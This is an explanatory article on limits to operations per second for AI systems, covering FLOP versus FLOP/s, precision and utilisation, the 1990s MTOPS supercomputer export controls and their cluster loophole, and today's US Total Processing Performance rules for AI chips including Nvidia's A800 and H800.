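# Limits on operations per second for AI systems: definition, measurement and enforcement

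## What operations per second measure

A limit on operations per second is a rule about how fast computing hardware, or an AI system running on it, may calculate. The United States used such limits in the 1990s to decide which supercomputers companies could export, and it uses a related measure for AI chips today. Researchers and campaigners have proposed similar limits for data centres, for single AI systems and for the computing that AI companies use for research. Speed matters because it determines how large a model a developer can train in a given time, and how many copies of a finished model an operator can run and how quickly.

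The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, mostly multiply large tables of numbers and add up the results, so counting these steps gives a fair first measure of the work. Speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), a unit researchers also use to estimate what the human brain does. One TFLOP/s is a trillion (10^12) operations per second. The running example here is Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, which peaks at about 1,000 TFLOP/s, or 10^15 FLOP/s, in the kind of arithmetic most developers use for training.

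### Rates and totals

A rate and a total are related in the same way as speed and distance:

total operations (FLOP) = rate (FLOP/s) × time (seconds)

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, the predecessor to the H100, which performs 312 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision. One A100 running at that speed for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

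A cluster, a group of chips on a fast shared network, with a combined speed of 10^20 FLOP/s would need a million seconds, about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. Real clusters never run at full speed, and at 40% of it the same work takes about 29 days.

The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report models whose training took more than 10^26 operations in total. In September 2024, some copies of a widely carried Associated Press story gave the figure as a speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* refers to a model trained on 10^26 floating-point operations "per second", or 100 septillion "calculations each second". The trade site SecurityWeek and the Malaysian newspaper The Star (2024) ran the same wording under the same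 headline. Other copies, including those from Tulane University's Murphy Institute and the local station KTVZ, omit "per second" and are correct.

Adding "per second" turns the order's threshold from a total number of operations into a speed. A speed of 10^26 FLOP/s would take about 100 billion H100s, so the order would have applied to nobody. A machine that fast would pass the real threshold in one second. Because the threshold was a total, the order applied to training runs that a company with 100,000 H100s could finish within a month or so. The ABC News version makes the same mistake about the European Union's AI Act, whose threshold is ten times lower, but it also says that this threshold already covers some systems in operation, which could only be true of a total.

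People easily confuse a total number of operations with a rate because "flops" can be the plural of FLOP (floating-point operation) or an abbreviation for "floating-point operations per second". Specialists make this mistake too. *Deep Ignorance*, a technical paper discussed below, uses one abbreviation for both the total operations in a training run and the speed of a chip, a few pages apart.

### Precision and sparsity

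The number of operations an H100 can perform per second depends on precision, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits. Neural networks tolerate much lower precision, and numbers with fewer bits take fewer resources to move and multiply. When Nvidia (2022) introduced the H100, it explained that going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage per number and doubles the chip's throughput. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, described 16-bit training as the industry standard and 8-bit training as showing promise. Developers have since gone lower. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) is about training with 4-bit numbers.

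A further doubling comes from sparsity. If a developer sets half of a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) to zero in a regular pattern, the H100 can skip the multiplications by zero. Manufacturers then advertise a "sparse" speed twice the ordinary, "dense" one. Nvidia's specification sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16-bit work, which is the sparse speed. Most training gets no benefit from sparsity. Engineers and regulators normally use the dense figure, 989 TFLOP/s.

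| Arithmetic on one H100 (SXM version) | Dense peak, trillions of operations per second | Sparse peak |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, general-purpose units | 34 | none |
| 64-bit, matrix units | 67 | none |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit, matrix units | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The same chip is more than a hundred times faster at the bottom of the table than at the top. A legal limit on operations per second therefore means little unless it specifies the precision. One remedy is to build precision into the measure, as the US export rules for AI chips do by multiplying speed by bit length. A rule also has to cover integer arithmetic. The H100 does 8-bit integer and 8-bit floating-point operations at the same speed, so anyone able to run a model on integers could avoid a limit that covers only floating-point speed.

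Software on the H100 can switch between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic from one layer of a model to the next, so a single workload may not fit one precision category. When several jobs share a chip at different precisions, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming that all of them use the smallest format. They accept that this may overstate the total, but prefer that to understating it.

### Theoretical peak and utilisation

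The speeds in the table are theoretical peaks, which a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilisation. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for training language models. Utilisation falls below 100% mainly because data takes time to travel through the chip's memory and some calculations cannot begin until others have finished.

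*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to keep dangerous knowledge out of AI models, reports its computing in unusual detail. It gives a measured average of 558 TFLOP/s per chip for training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 128 H100s, which is 56% of the dense 16-bit peak. It also cites an engineering handbook in which even a test program that only multiplies matrices reaches at most about 795 TFLOP/s. Running 128 chips at 558 TFLOP/s for about five days comes to 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the paper's total for one run.

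The 56% utilisation figure includes repeated calculations. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a small chunk of text). The runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about 8.3, mostly because the software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. Many engineers leave out the repeated work because it adds nothing to the model, and doing so here lowers utilisation to about 41%. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) also tells developers that they need not count this kind of recomputation. A meter on the chip would count it, so for runs like these its total would be more than a third higher than the total counted under the guidelines.

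Other recent figures lie toward the lower end of the range. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 43% and 41% for two openly published language models. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish legal language, reports medians between about 19% and 21% on up to 400 H100s. Newer chips have not clearly raised these figures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running on a version of Nvidia's B300, and 18% once the slow periods after restarts are included. That chip's dense 16-bit peak is 2,250 TFLOP/s, more than twice the H100's. At 21% it delivers about 470 TFLOP/s of useful work, against about 400 for the H100s in *Deep Ignorance*, counted the same way. The models were very different, so this is not a fair comparison of the chips, but it does show that doubling the peak does not guarantee a similar gain in useful work.

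Percentages of this kind also depend on the peak used as the denominator. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides the useful work in its 4-bit runs by the chip's 16-bit peak. The result is a good measure of training speed but, as the paper points out, a poor measure of how busy the 4-bit circuits are.

Utilisation can fall much further during inference, when a finished model is producing outputs. The H100's memory supplies 3.35 trillion bytes per second, and its matrix units can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the chip must do about 295 operations per byte to use its full arithmetic capacity. A model generating text for one user at a time requires only about one operation per byte, because the chip uses each two-byte parameter for one multiplication and one addition before fetching the next. This leaves more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity idle. Operators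 can raise utilisation by batching, which means processing many requests together so that the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for all of them.

*An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured the effect of batching on a single H100. With simple software that handled requests one at a time, an audio model called Bagpiper produced about 53 tokens per second and used just under 0.1% of the chip's peak. With batching, the same model on the same chip produced about 5,700 tokens per second, more than a hundred times as many, and used about 10% of the peak.

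An inspector can calculate a system's theoretical peak speed from a specification sheet and a chip count, without seeing how the chips are used. However, a ceiling on the peak would still let operators get far more work out of the hardware they are allowed to have. A ceiling on achieved speed would follow the work more closely, but it would require measurements from inside the data centre, which the operator controls.

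### What a limit can apply to, and what happens at the line

A single chip is the simplest thing to limit. Its peak operations per second are public, few companies make such chips, and a government can apply the limit when a chip is sold or crosses a border.

Limiting a cluster requires a definition of which chips belong together. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, reproduces the definition from SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines connected by a data-centre network faster than 100 gigabits per second, usable for training AI, with a "theoretical maximum" of at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second. This definition used peak rather than achieved speed and covered integer operations, but it didn't specify a precision. According to Erben and colleagues, the cluster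 that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. Its peak speed was 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second at dense 16-bit precision, about 1% below the threshold, but about twice the threshold at 8-bit precision or at 16-bit with sparsity.

A limit could instead cover all the chips a company owns or rents, wherever they are. That avoids the argument over network cables, but the regulator must find out who controls which machines. Finally, a limit could apply to one running AI system, as in a ceiling proposed by physicist Anthony Aguirre. Counting chips is not enough here, because a system may use part of a chip or be spread over thousands. Erben and colleagues note that when several programs share a chip, current tools cannot measure each program's share of its utilisation. They raise this as a difficulty for measuring training, but it would be a bigger one for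 any rule about a single system in a data centre that runs many.

Governments choose what happens when a system crosses the limit separately from the limit itself. Crossing it may trigger a licence requirement, as with exports of fast chips, where the sale can go ahead if the government agrees. It may instead trigger a duty to report, as the cluster threshold in the Biden order did, or a ban. How exact the measurement has to be depends heavily on the consequence. If a reporting rule is ambiguous by a factor of two, some companies file a form unnecessarily, but the same ambiguity in a ban can leave it unclear whether a data centre worth billions of dollars may operate.

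### Why training thresholds are totals

The best-known computing thresholds in AI law do not limit operations per second. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, however fast the training ran. The Act does not forbid such a model, but the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

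Heim and Koessler explain why thresholds use the total number of operations in training. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between this total and how well a model performs. The total is also easy to calculate, and it rises with cost, so a threshold spares small developers. Developers can estimate it before training with a simple formula based on the number of parameters and the amount of data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from this formula, close to the 4.06 × 10^25 they get from a detailed calculation.

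A ceiling on operations per second would limit the total compute of a training run only if the run also had a deadline, because a developer could otherwise stay under the ceiling and train for longer. About 800 H100s at 40% utilisation, for example, reach 10^25 FLOP in a year. No law sets a deadline, but the length of training runs is limited in practice. Erben and colleagues report that leading runs last two to four months and will probably never exceed a year.

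Speed can still be used to calculate total operations. The European Commission's guidelines let developers multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the theoretical peak speed and the average utilisation. In one of its examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at a peak of 989 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%. The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever its precision. This has little effect on a total, since a training run takes about the same number of operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but it would matter for a peak speed, which doubles on the same chip when the format changes from 16-bit to 8-bit.

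The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted by ABC News, sees "no clear scientific support" for using training totals as a stand-in for risk. Heim and Koessler concede that the measure is crude and becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, and defend it only as a first filter that tells regulators which models to examine. Since they wrote, newer models have come to do more of their calculation while answering, and Erben and colleagues say that this has weakened the link between the computing used in the main phase of training and what a model can do. The training total is also the same whether the operator runs the finished model on ten chips or on a hundred thousand.

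## Supercomputer export limits, 1990s to 2006

The United States restricted computer exports by speed long before anyone proposed speed limits for AI. In 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required exporters to get a licence before selling the fastest ones to many countries. It wanted to keep powerful machines out of foreign programmes for nuclear weapons, missiles and code-breaking without stopping ordinary sales. The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged the system a failure in its report *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*.

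Controlling supercomputer exports looked manageable at first. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a background study for Congress, describes a market with only a few supercomputers, nearly all from American firms. Japan was the other main producer, and the American and Japanese governments had coordinated their sales to third countries since 1984.

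### How manufacturers calculated MTOPS

The measure was formally called composite theoretical performance (CTP). *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that ran the controls, set out a three-step calculation for manufacturers.

The first step was to find the rate R of each "computing element", usually a single arithmetic unit, in millions of operations per second. For a floating-point unit, R was its addition or multiplication speed, whichever was higher. For a unit that handled only whole numbers, R was a third of its addition speed. Manufacturers calculated these theoretical peaks from the shortest execution times they were willing to certify.

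The second step adjusted the rate for word length, an older name for precision:

theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + word length / 96)

The factor in brackets is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. Manufacturers did this calculation for every word length the unit supported and kept the highest result.

The last step combined the units, counting the fastest in full and the rest at a discount. If the units shared a memory, each of the rest counted at 75%. If they had separate memories and exchanged data over channels, the percentage fell as the number of units grew, from 75% for the first few dozen to 30% for any beyond the 256th, and slow channels reduced it further.

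Manufacturers were not to add together the performance of machines that communicated over a local network or through software. Ten computers on an office network counted as ten separate computers, however closely they worked together. In 1994 this simplification was sensible because few buyers could get supercomputer performance by networking computers.

### A limit that followed the market

The Commerce Department defined a supercomputer as a machine of 195 MTOPS or more in 1992, and raised the threshold to 1,500 in February 1994. The United States had wanted 2,000, but Japan would not go beyond 1,500. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 needed no licence, and Tier 4 states such as Iran and Libya could buy almost nothing. Most of the later argument concerned Tier 3, about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

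| From | Limit (MTOPS) | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | US definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | US definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Tier 3 |
| August 1999 | 2,000 military, 12,300 civilian | Tier 3 |
| Early 2000 | 6,500 military, 20,000 civilian | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
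| March 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
| December 2003 | 190,000 | All countries except those under embargo or sanctions |

Exporters needed a licence to sell to known weapons programmes throughout this period. The last row repeats the previous limit but marks a reduction in paperwork. Until then, a computer between 28,000 and 190,000 MTOPS could go to a Tier 3 country only under a licence exception, which carried conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security, as the export office had been renamed, announced in its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) that such machines now needed neither a licence nor an exception. From February 1994 to December 2003, the limit doubled about every 17 months on average.

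The reasoning behind the 1996 figures came largely from a Stanford University study of the controls, commissioned by the Defense and Commerce Departments. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) examined which computers a government could still control and what limits would therefore be viable. According to a 1998 GAO review, the argument for the civilian figure was that trying to control computers below 7,000 MTOPS would become increasingly ineffective, damage the credibility of the controls and burden the computer industry needlessly.

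A follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), named three premises that must all hold for controls to work: some important national security problems need fast computers, some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue those problems, and the computers have features that make effective control possible.

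The first and last premises bound any threshold. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that a foreign buyer can get anyway, and a limit set below it reduces exporters' sales without stopping anyone. The upper bound is the speed of the slowest computer that can do the weapons work worth preventing. If the lower bound rises past the upper one, no threshold can satisfy both premises.

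The 1998 study listed 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Goodman and his colleagues warned that these ratings were only a rough guide, since a problem that runs on one machine may not run on another with an equal or higher rating. They had also asked US security agencies which countries could make use of such computers, and had received few answers.

In practice the lower bound drove the policy. When President Clinton raised the Tier 3 limit to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, his justification to Congress relied on what chip makers expected to sell. The fastest mass-market processor was then rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and a 6,100 MTOPS processor was due that autumn. The industry expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS, just below the new limit, to be widely available in early 2001.

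GAO objected that the president's report covered only 22 of the 172 military applications and did not assess how their spread would affect US security. Forty-seven of the 172 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the decision had just opened to civilian buyers. This is a serious objection to any limit that rises as faster computers become widely available, because simulating a warhead is no less dangerous when the necessary computer is common. But a lower limit would have required the government to control machines that companies were about to ship by the tens of thousands a month.

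### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

The best-known ordinary computer to exceed the export limit is Apple's Power Mac G4, which went on sale on 31 August 1999. According to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*, Steve Jobs told the launch audience that the government classified it as a supercomputer and that "we are prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide". Apple made a television advertisement showing tanks surrounding the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* describes a Pentagon ban on sales in 50 countries.

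The actual rule was milder. The technology site TechJunkie gives the 450 MHz model's rating as 2,775 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), in force four weeks before the launch, allowed civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries to have computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries. Officials then had ten days to object, and if they did, the exporter needed a licence. Within Tier 3, Apple needed a licence from the start only for military and weapons-related buyers. Sales to Tier 4 were nearly impossible, even for far slower machines. On 23 January 2000 the notification threshold rose to 6,500 MTOPS, well above the G4's rating. The 28,000 MTOPS limit came only with the August 2000 decision, although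 TechJunkie reports a rise from 2,000 to 28,000 in January.

The G4's rating is a good example of how the formula worked. In each clock cycle the chip could do four 32-bit additions and four 32-bit multiplications in a special unit for media and graphics, plus one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication in its ordinary floating-point unit. The rule treated additions and multiplications in the same cycle as the work of separate elements. At 450 million cycles per second, each group of four 32-bit operations comes to 4 × 450 × 2/3 = 1,200 MTOPS, and each 64-bit operation to 450. With one element in full and the other three at 75%, the total matches the published rating:

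1,200 + 0.75 × (1,200 + 450 + 450) = 2,775 MTOPS

The G4's ordinary unit alone would have scored about 790, far below the 2,000 threshold. The G4 counted as a "supercomputer" because of its arithmetic on short numbers, which was used for images and sound and did little for the 64-bit simulations that worried the government.

Japan, not the United States, restricted exports of Sony's PlayStation 2, and it did not do so because of a speed limit. In April 2000 the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* reported that Japan's Trade Ministry had labelled the console adaptable for military use. A Japanese newspaper attributed this to the console's fast image processing, which resembled that of missile guidance systems. Japanese law required a licence for any shipment of such goods worth more than $472. The console cost $376, so a traveller could take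 one abroad without a licence, but not two. Hong (2000), writing for the trade site Game Developer, reported that the ministry had first restricted the console in March because of its encryption technology, and that by 18 April it was moving to simplify the procedure.

Ordinary computers later exceeded the old limits. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers of 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, many of these would have needed a licence for export to a civilian buyer in China.

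### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

The government could deal with faster desktops by raising the limit, but clusters were harder to control because a buyer could assemble one from computers that were each below any reasonable limit. In May 1999, a technical committee advising the Commerce Department reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed this in February 2000. The August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS was therefore well below what a buyer could already assemble without a licence.

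GAO's main argument was that machines could be linked into clusters. Livermore's analysts wrote that linking them added only 10% to 30% to their cost, and that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". The necessary software was widely available, and universities around the world taught students how to program clusters. GAO printed a photograph of a working cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country.

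The 70,000 figure needs care because it is itself in MTOPS. GAO warned that multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines in a cluster gives a wrong answer, since it ignores the time needed to hand out tasks and exchange results. Livermore estimated that clusters of commercial parts performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. A cluster could therefore do less useful work than a single machine with the same rating. The limit was still ineffective, because a buyer could add more machines and the rules did not count them together.

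Government experts and computer companies also told GAO that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which individual machines needed a licence. The rating depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or move it between its parts. At a Defense Department meeting in December 1997, specialists had found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. They still thought the measure good enough for single processors, but by 2000 few people would defend even that use.

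The auditors had thus found two separate faults: the measure was inaccurate, and the government applied it to one machine at a time. A better measure could cure only the first. This was the trouble with the three replacements that the Commerce Department's committee had examined:

- **Counting processors.** This was simpler than calculating MTOPS, and the limit would not need raising every time processors improved. But the industry had no agreed definition of a processor, and very fast or unusual ones would have needed exceptions.
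- **Measuring power dissipation.** Japan used a ratio based on watts per MTOPS and the size of the computer's case to judge environmental effects. The committee rejected it because two equally fast computers could get different scores if they had different cases, power supplies or disk drives.
- **Running a common benchmark.** The committee considered Linpack, a standard test program, which would have measured achieved speed in place of a theoretical peak. But the result changed with the operating system, and an exporter might not know which one the customer would use. Some industry representatives added that companies would never agree on a benchmark and that designers could find ways around any they chose.

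None of the three would have stopped a buyer from linking uncontrolled machines. GAO collected nine other ideas, a few of which addressed clusters. One was to control the switches and interface cards that connect computers, but these were fairly cheap and factories around the world made them. Another was to attach a remote monitor to each exported machine. This would have required the buyer's cooperation, and officials thought that an owner left alone with the monitor could tamper with it undetected. The monitor also could not have shown what the computer was being used for.

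Livermore's analysis pointed to a third option of raising the limit to what clusters could then achieve, which was 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS. This would make the rules consistent by giving up control of all slower computers. The new limit of 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 had much the same effect. Clinton said at the time that he would rather end the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but the 1997 law required him to keep them.

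GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene a panel of experts to examine all the options. The Energy Department agreed. The Commerce and Defense Departments accepted the findings about clusters and MTOPS but rejected the panel, saying a review was already under way. GAO asked for documents from this review but received none.

### What the controls could still delay

Supporters of the controls conceded many of these technical points but argued that an imperfect limit could still be useful. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to operate. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The resulting delay would vary by country, and Livermore's analysts expected it to matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap.

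Clusters did not suit calculations that cannot be divided into parts that run in parallel, because adding machines does not speed them up. They also did not suit battlefield systems that need an immediate answer. For such work a buyer needed a single very fast machine, and GAO accepted that a threshold on those machines could still be effective. Industry experts estimated that about 300 traditional supercomputers with specialised processors were sold each year, few enough for officials to review each sale.

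The largest supercomputers were also far more powerful than the best clusters. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000) records testimony from Dan Hoydysh, who represented computer exporters. He described a 2,500-processor machine that France had ordered to simulate nuclear tests, rated at roughly 5 million MTOPS, about 70 times the rating of the best clusters that GAO reported. Hoydysh wanted the government to lift controls on business servers with two, four or eight processors, but did not propose abolishing controls on supercomputers.

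At the same hearing, Gary Milhollin, who ran a research project on nuclear arms control, opposed even the more modest principle that American firms should be free to sell whatever foreign firms already sell. He said that by this reasoning the United States would have to allow sales of switches for nuclear weapons and special steel for uranium centrifuges. The United States had always used its fastest computers to design nuclear weapons and break codes, and he expected other countries to do the same.

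Milhollin's example was Russia, which had obtained American computers illegally and announced that it would use them to design nuclear weapons. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Russia evaded the licence rules to acquire 16 IBM computers and installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre, which opened in the same city in October 1999. Although the controls had not kept the computers out of Arzamas-16, they gave Washington grounds to demand their removal.

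Checking how buyers used their computers proved much harder than checking the machines' speed. Manufacturers calculated the MTOPS rating from their own specifications, and officials could repeat the calculation. The 1997 law also required officials to check on machines after delivery to Tier 3 countries. Harold Johnson of GAO told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that these visits could reveal whether a machine had been moved, but not what it was calculating. That required examining the computer's internal records, which was expensive and intrusive. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue, although some were for computers no longer fast enough to be controlled. China had also refused access to some advanced machines.

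McLoughlin and Fergusson report another argument for MTOPS, that it gave companies and officials a common scale and nobody had a clearly better one. Several years passed before the government adopted a replacement.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The 40 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, agreed on a replacement measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) added it to US rules the following April. The unit of APP is the weighted teraFLOPS (WT), a trillion adjusted floating-point operations per second.

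To calculate APP, a manufacturer takes each processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, multiplies it by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind, and adds up the results across the computer. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. The rule requires it to have at least two vector units and eight vector registers that each hold at least 64 numbers, so the small media units in desktop chips do not qualify. Exporters needed a licence to send a computer above 0.75 WT to many destinations.

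Take a computer with 256 ordinary processors, each of which performs four 64-bit operations per cycle at 2 billion cycles per second. Each processor reaches 8 billion FLOP/s, or 0.008 TFLOP/s, so the score is

256 × 0.008 × 0.3 = 0.61 WT

and the computer is under the limit. A machine with 64 vector processors of 0.016 TFLOP/s each has half the raw speed, but it scores

64 × 0.016 × 0.9 = 0.92 WT

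and is over it. In raw 64-bit speed, the limit was 2.5 TFLOP/s for ordinary processors and about 0.83 TFLOP/s for vector processors.

The bureau dropped short-word arithmetic because cheap processors, such as the G4, all had media units for short numbers by then. Counting those operations overstated the scientific value of ordinary computers by up to a factor of two, and made the calculation harder with no benefit to security. Under the old formula, a rack of mass-market processors could score the same as a purpose-built vector machine that was far more useful for weapons research. Officials described the weight of 0.3 as a rough approximation of how the two kinds of computer compared over a representative range of applications. APP therefore partly addresses the complaint that theoretical peaks differ from real performance, although a single average cannot fit every program.

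The bureau had also looked again at counting processors and at formulas that included memory or network speed. It rejected them because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than MTOPS had. A peak rate for 64-bit arithmetic was cruder, but it came from existing industry standards and anyone with a specification sheet could calculate it.

APP did not close the gap that GAO had found, because its rules still barred manufacturers from adding together processors that communicate over local networks or through software. The bureau said the 0.75 WT limit took account of Chinese clusters of commercial parts that already appeared on the Top 500 list of the world's fastest computers. The controls now concentrated on expensive, specially built machines that a foreign buyer could not easily copy. The bureau expected licence applications to fall by about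 90%, or six fewer applications over the next six months.

Fixed limits went out of date in the new unit, as they had in the old one. A single H100, at 67 TFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, would score about 20 WT, which is about 27 times the 2006 limit for an entire computer. APP's use of 64-bit arithmetic also made it unsuitable for AI. A processor that cannot do 64-bit calculations scores zero, however fast it is at the 16-bit and 8-bit work that neural networks need. The later US limits on AI chips therefore use a different measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which again counts operations on shorter numbers.

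## US speed limits on AI chips and rented computing

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to limit exports of AI chips to China by speed. APP, the 64-bit measure in force since 2006, was unsuitable for AI, so the bureau introduced a new one. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. BIS set these thresholds so that they just covered the A100, then Nvidia's main AI chip, which scored 4,992 and could exchange data at exactly 600 GB/s.

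The same rule also restricted the supply of American technology for any Chinese computer that could reach 100,000 TFLOP/s at 64 bits, or 200,000 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold.

### Total Processing Performance

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the product of speed and bit length its present name, Total Processing Performance (TPP), and a fuller definition:

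TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, hence the factor of 2, and so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed that the manufacturer advertises. For the H100 at 16 bits:

TPP = 2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The manufacturer repeats the calculation for every bit length the chip supports, adding up all the processing units each time, and keeps the highest result. It must use the chip's speed on dense matrices, not sparse ones.

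Multiplying by bit length addresses the main ambiguity in a plain speed limit, which is that a chip's operations per second depend on the length of the numbers it processes. The H100 does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP is about 15,800 at either length. The cluster definition in California's SB 1047 did not adjust for bit length.

TPP also counts low-precision arithmetic again, after APP had excluded it. In 64-bit work, the H100's matrix units score 67 × 64, or about 4,300, which is below the 4,800 limit, so the chip needs a licence only because of its speed at lower precision.

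### Three ways to weight precision

TPP is one of several ways to compare operations on numbers of different lengths. The simplest alternative is to count every operation equally. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple has suggested a "standard FLOP", which gives each number format its own coefficient. The table shows the H100's TPP and its plain operation count. The last column shows the coefficient, relative to 16-bit operations, that each format would need under a system like Dalrymple's for the chip to score the same in all of them.

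| H100 matrix units | Plain count, trillions per second | TPP | Coefficient for an equal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 4,288 | 14.8 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 15,824 | 1 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 | 0.5 |

The plain count makes the chip look 30 times faster at 8 bits than at 64. TPP narrows the gap to a factor of under four. A gap remains because TPP gives a 64-bit operation only four times the weight of a 16-bit one, while this chip can do about 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second. This is partly because the number of transistors needed to multiply two numbers grows much faster than the numbers' length, and partly because Nvidia chose to devote little of the chip to 64-bit work.

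The same mismatch now appears at low bit lengths. Nvidia's B300 does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and, in one common version, about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The 4-bit rate is six times the 16-bit rate, although the difference in bit length alone would suggest four times. The chip's TPP is therefore about 36,000 at 16 bits but 54,000 at 4 bits, and the rules use the higher figure. A manufacturer that adds 4-bit circuits raises its chip's legal rating even if the chip gets no faster at 16-bit training.

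A list of coefficients could correct this by giving 4-bit operations a weight of one sixth. But someone would have to choose each weight and revise it as chip designs changed, and chip makers would have an interest in every revision. TPP avoids these decisions because the number format determines the bit length.

Weighting operations by bit length works better for a limit on hardware than for a limit on the total operations used in training. A developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would halve the weighted training total but end up with much the same model. The European Commission avoids this problem under the AI Act by counting operations without weighting them.

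### The A800 and H800

Nvidia first responded to the 2022 limits with the A800, an A100 with the same arithmetic speed but with its chip-to-chip links slowed from 600 to 400 GB/s. Exporters needed a licence only for chips over both the arithmetic and link-speed limits, so Nvidia could sell the A800 to China without one. In 2023 it made the H800 by slowing the H100's links from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800 kept a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800.

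Link speed matters because developers divide a large training run among many chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. Slow links leave the chips' arithmetic units idle, but programmers can reduce the idle time by having chips calculate while data is in transit. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, published in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, and V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time.

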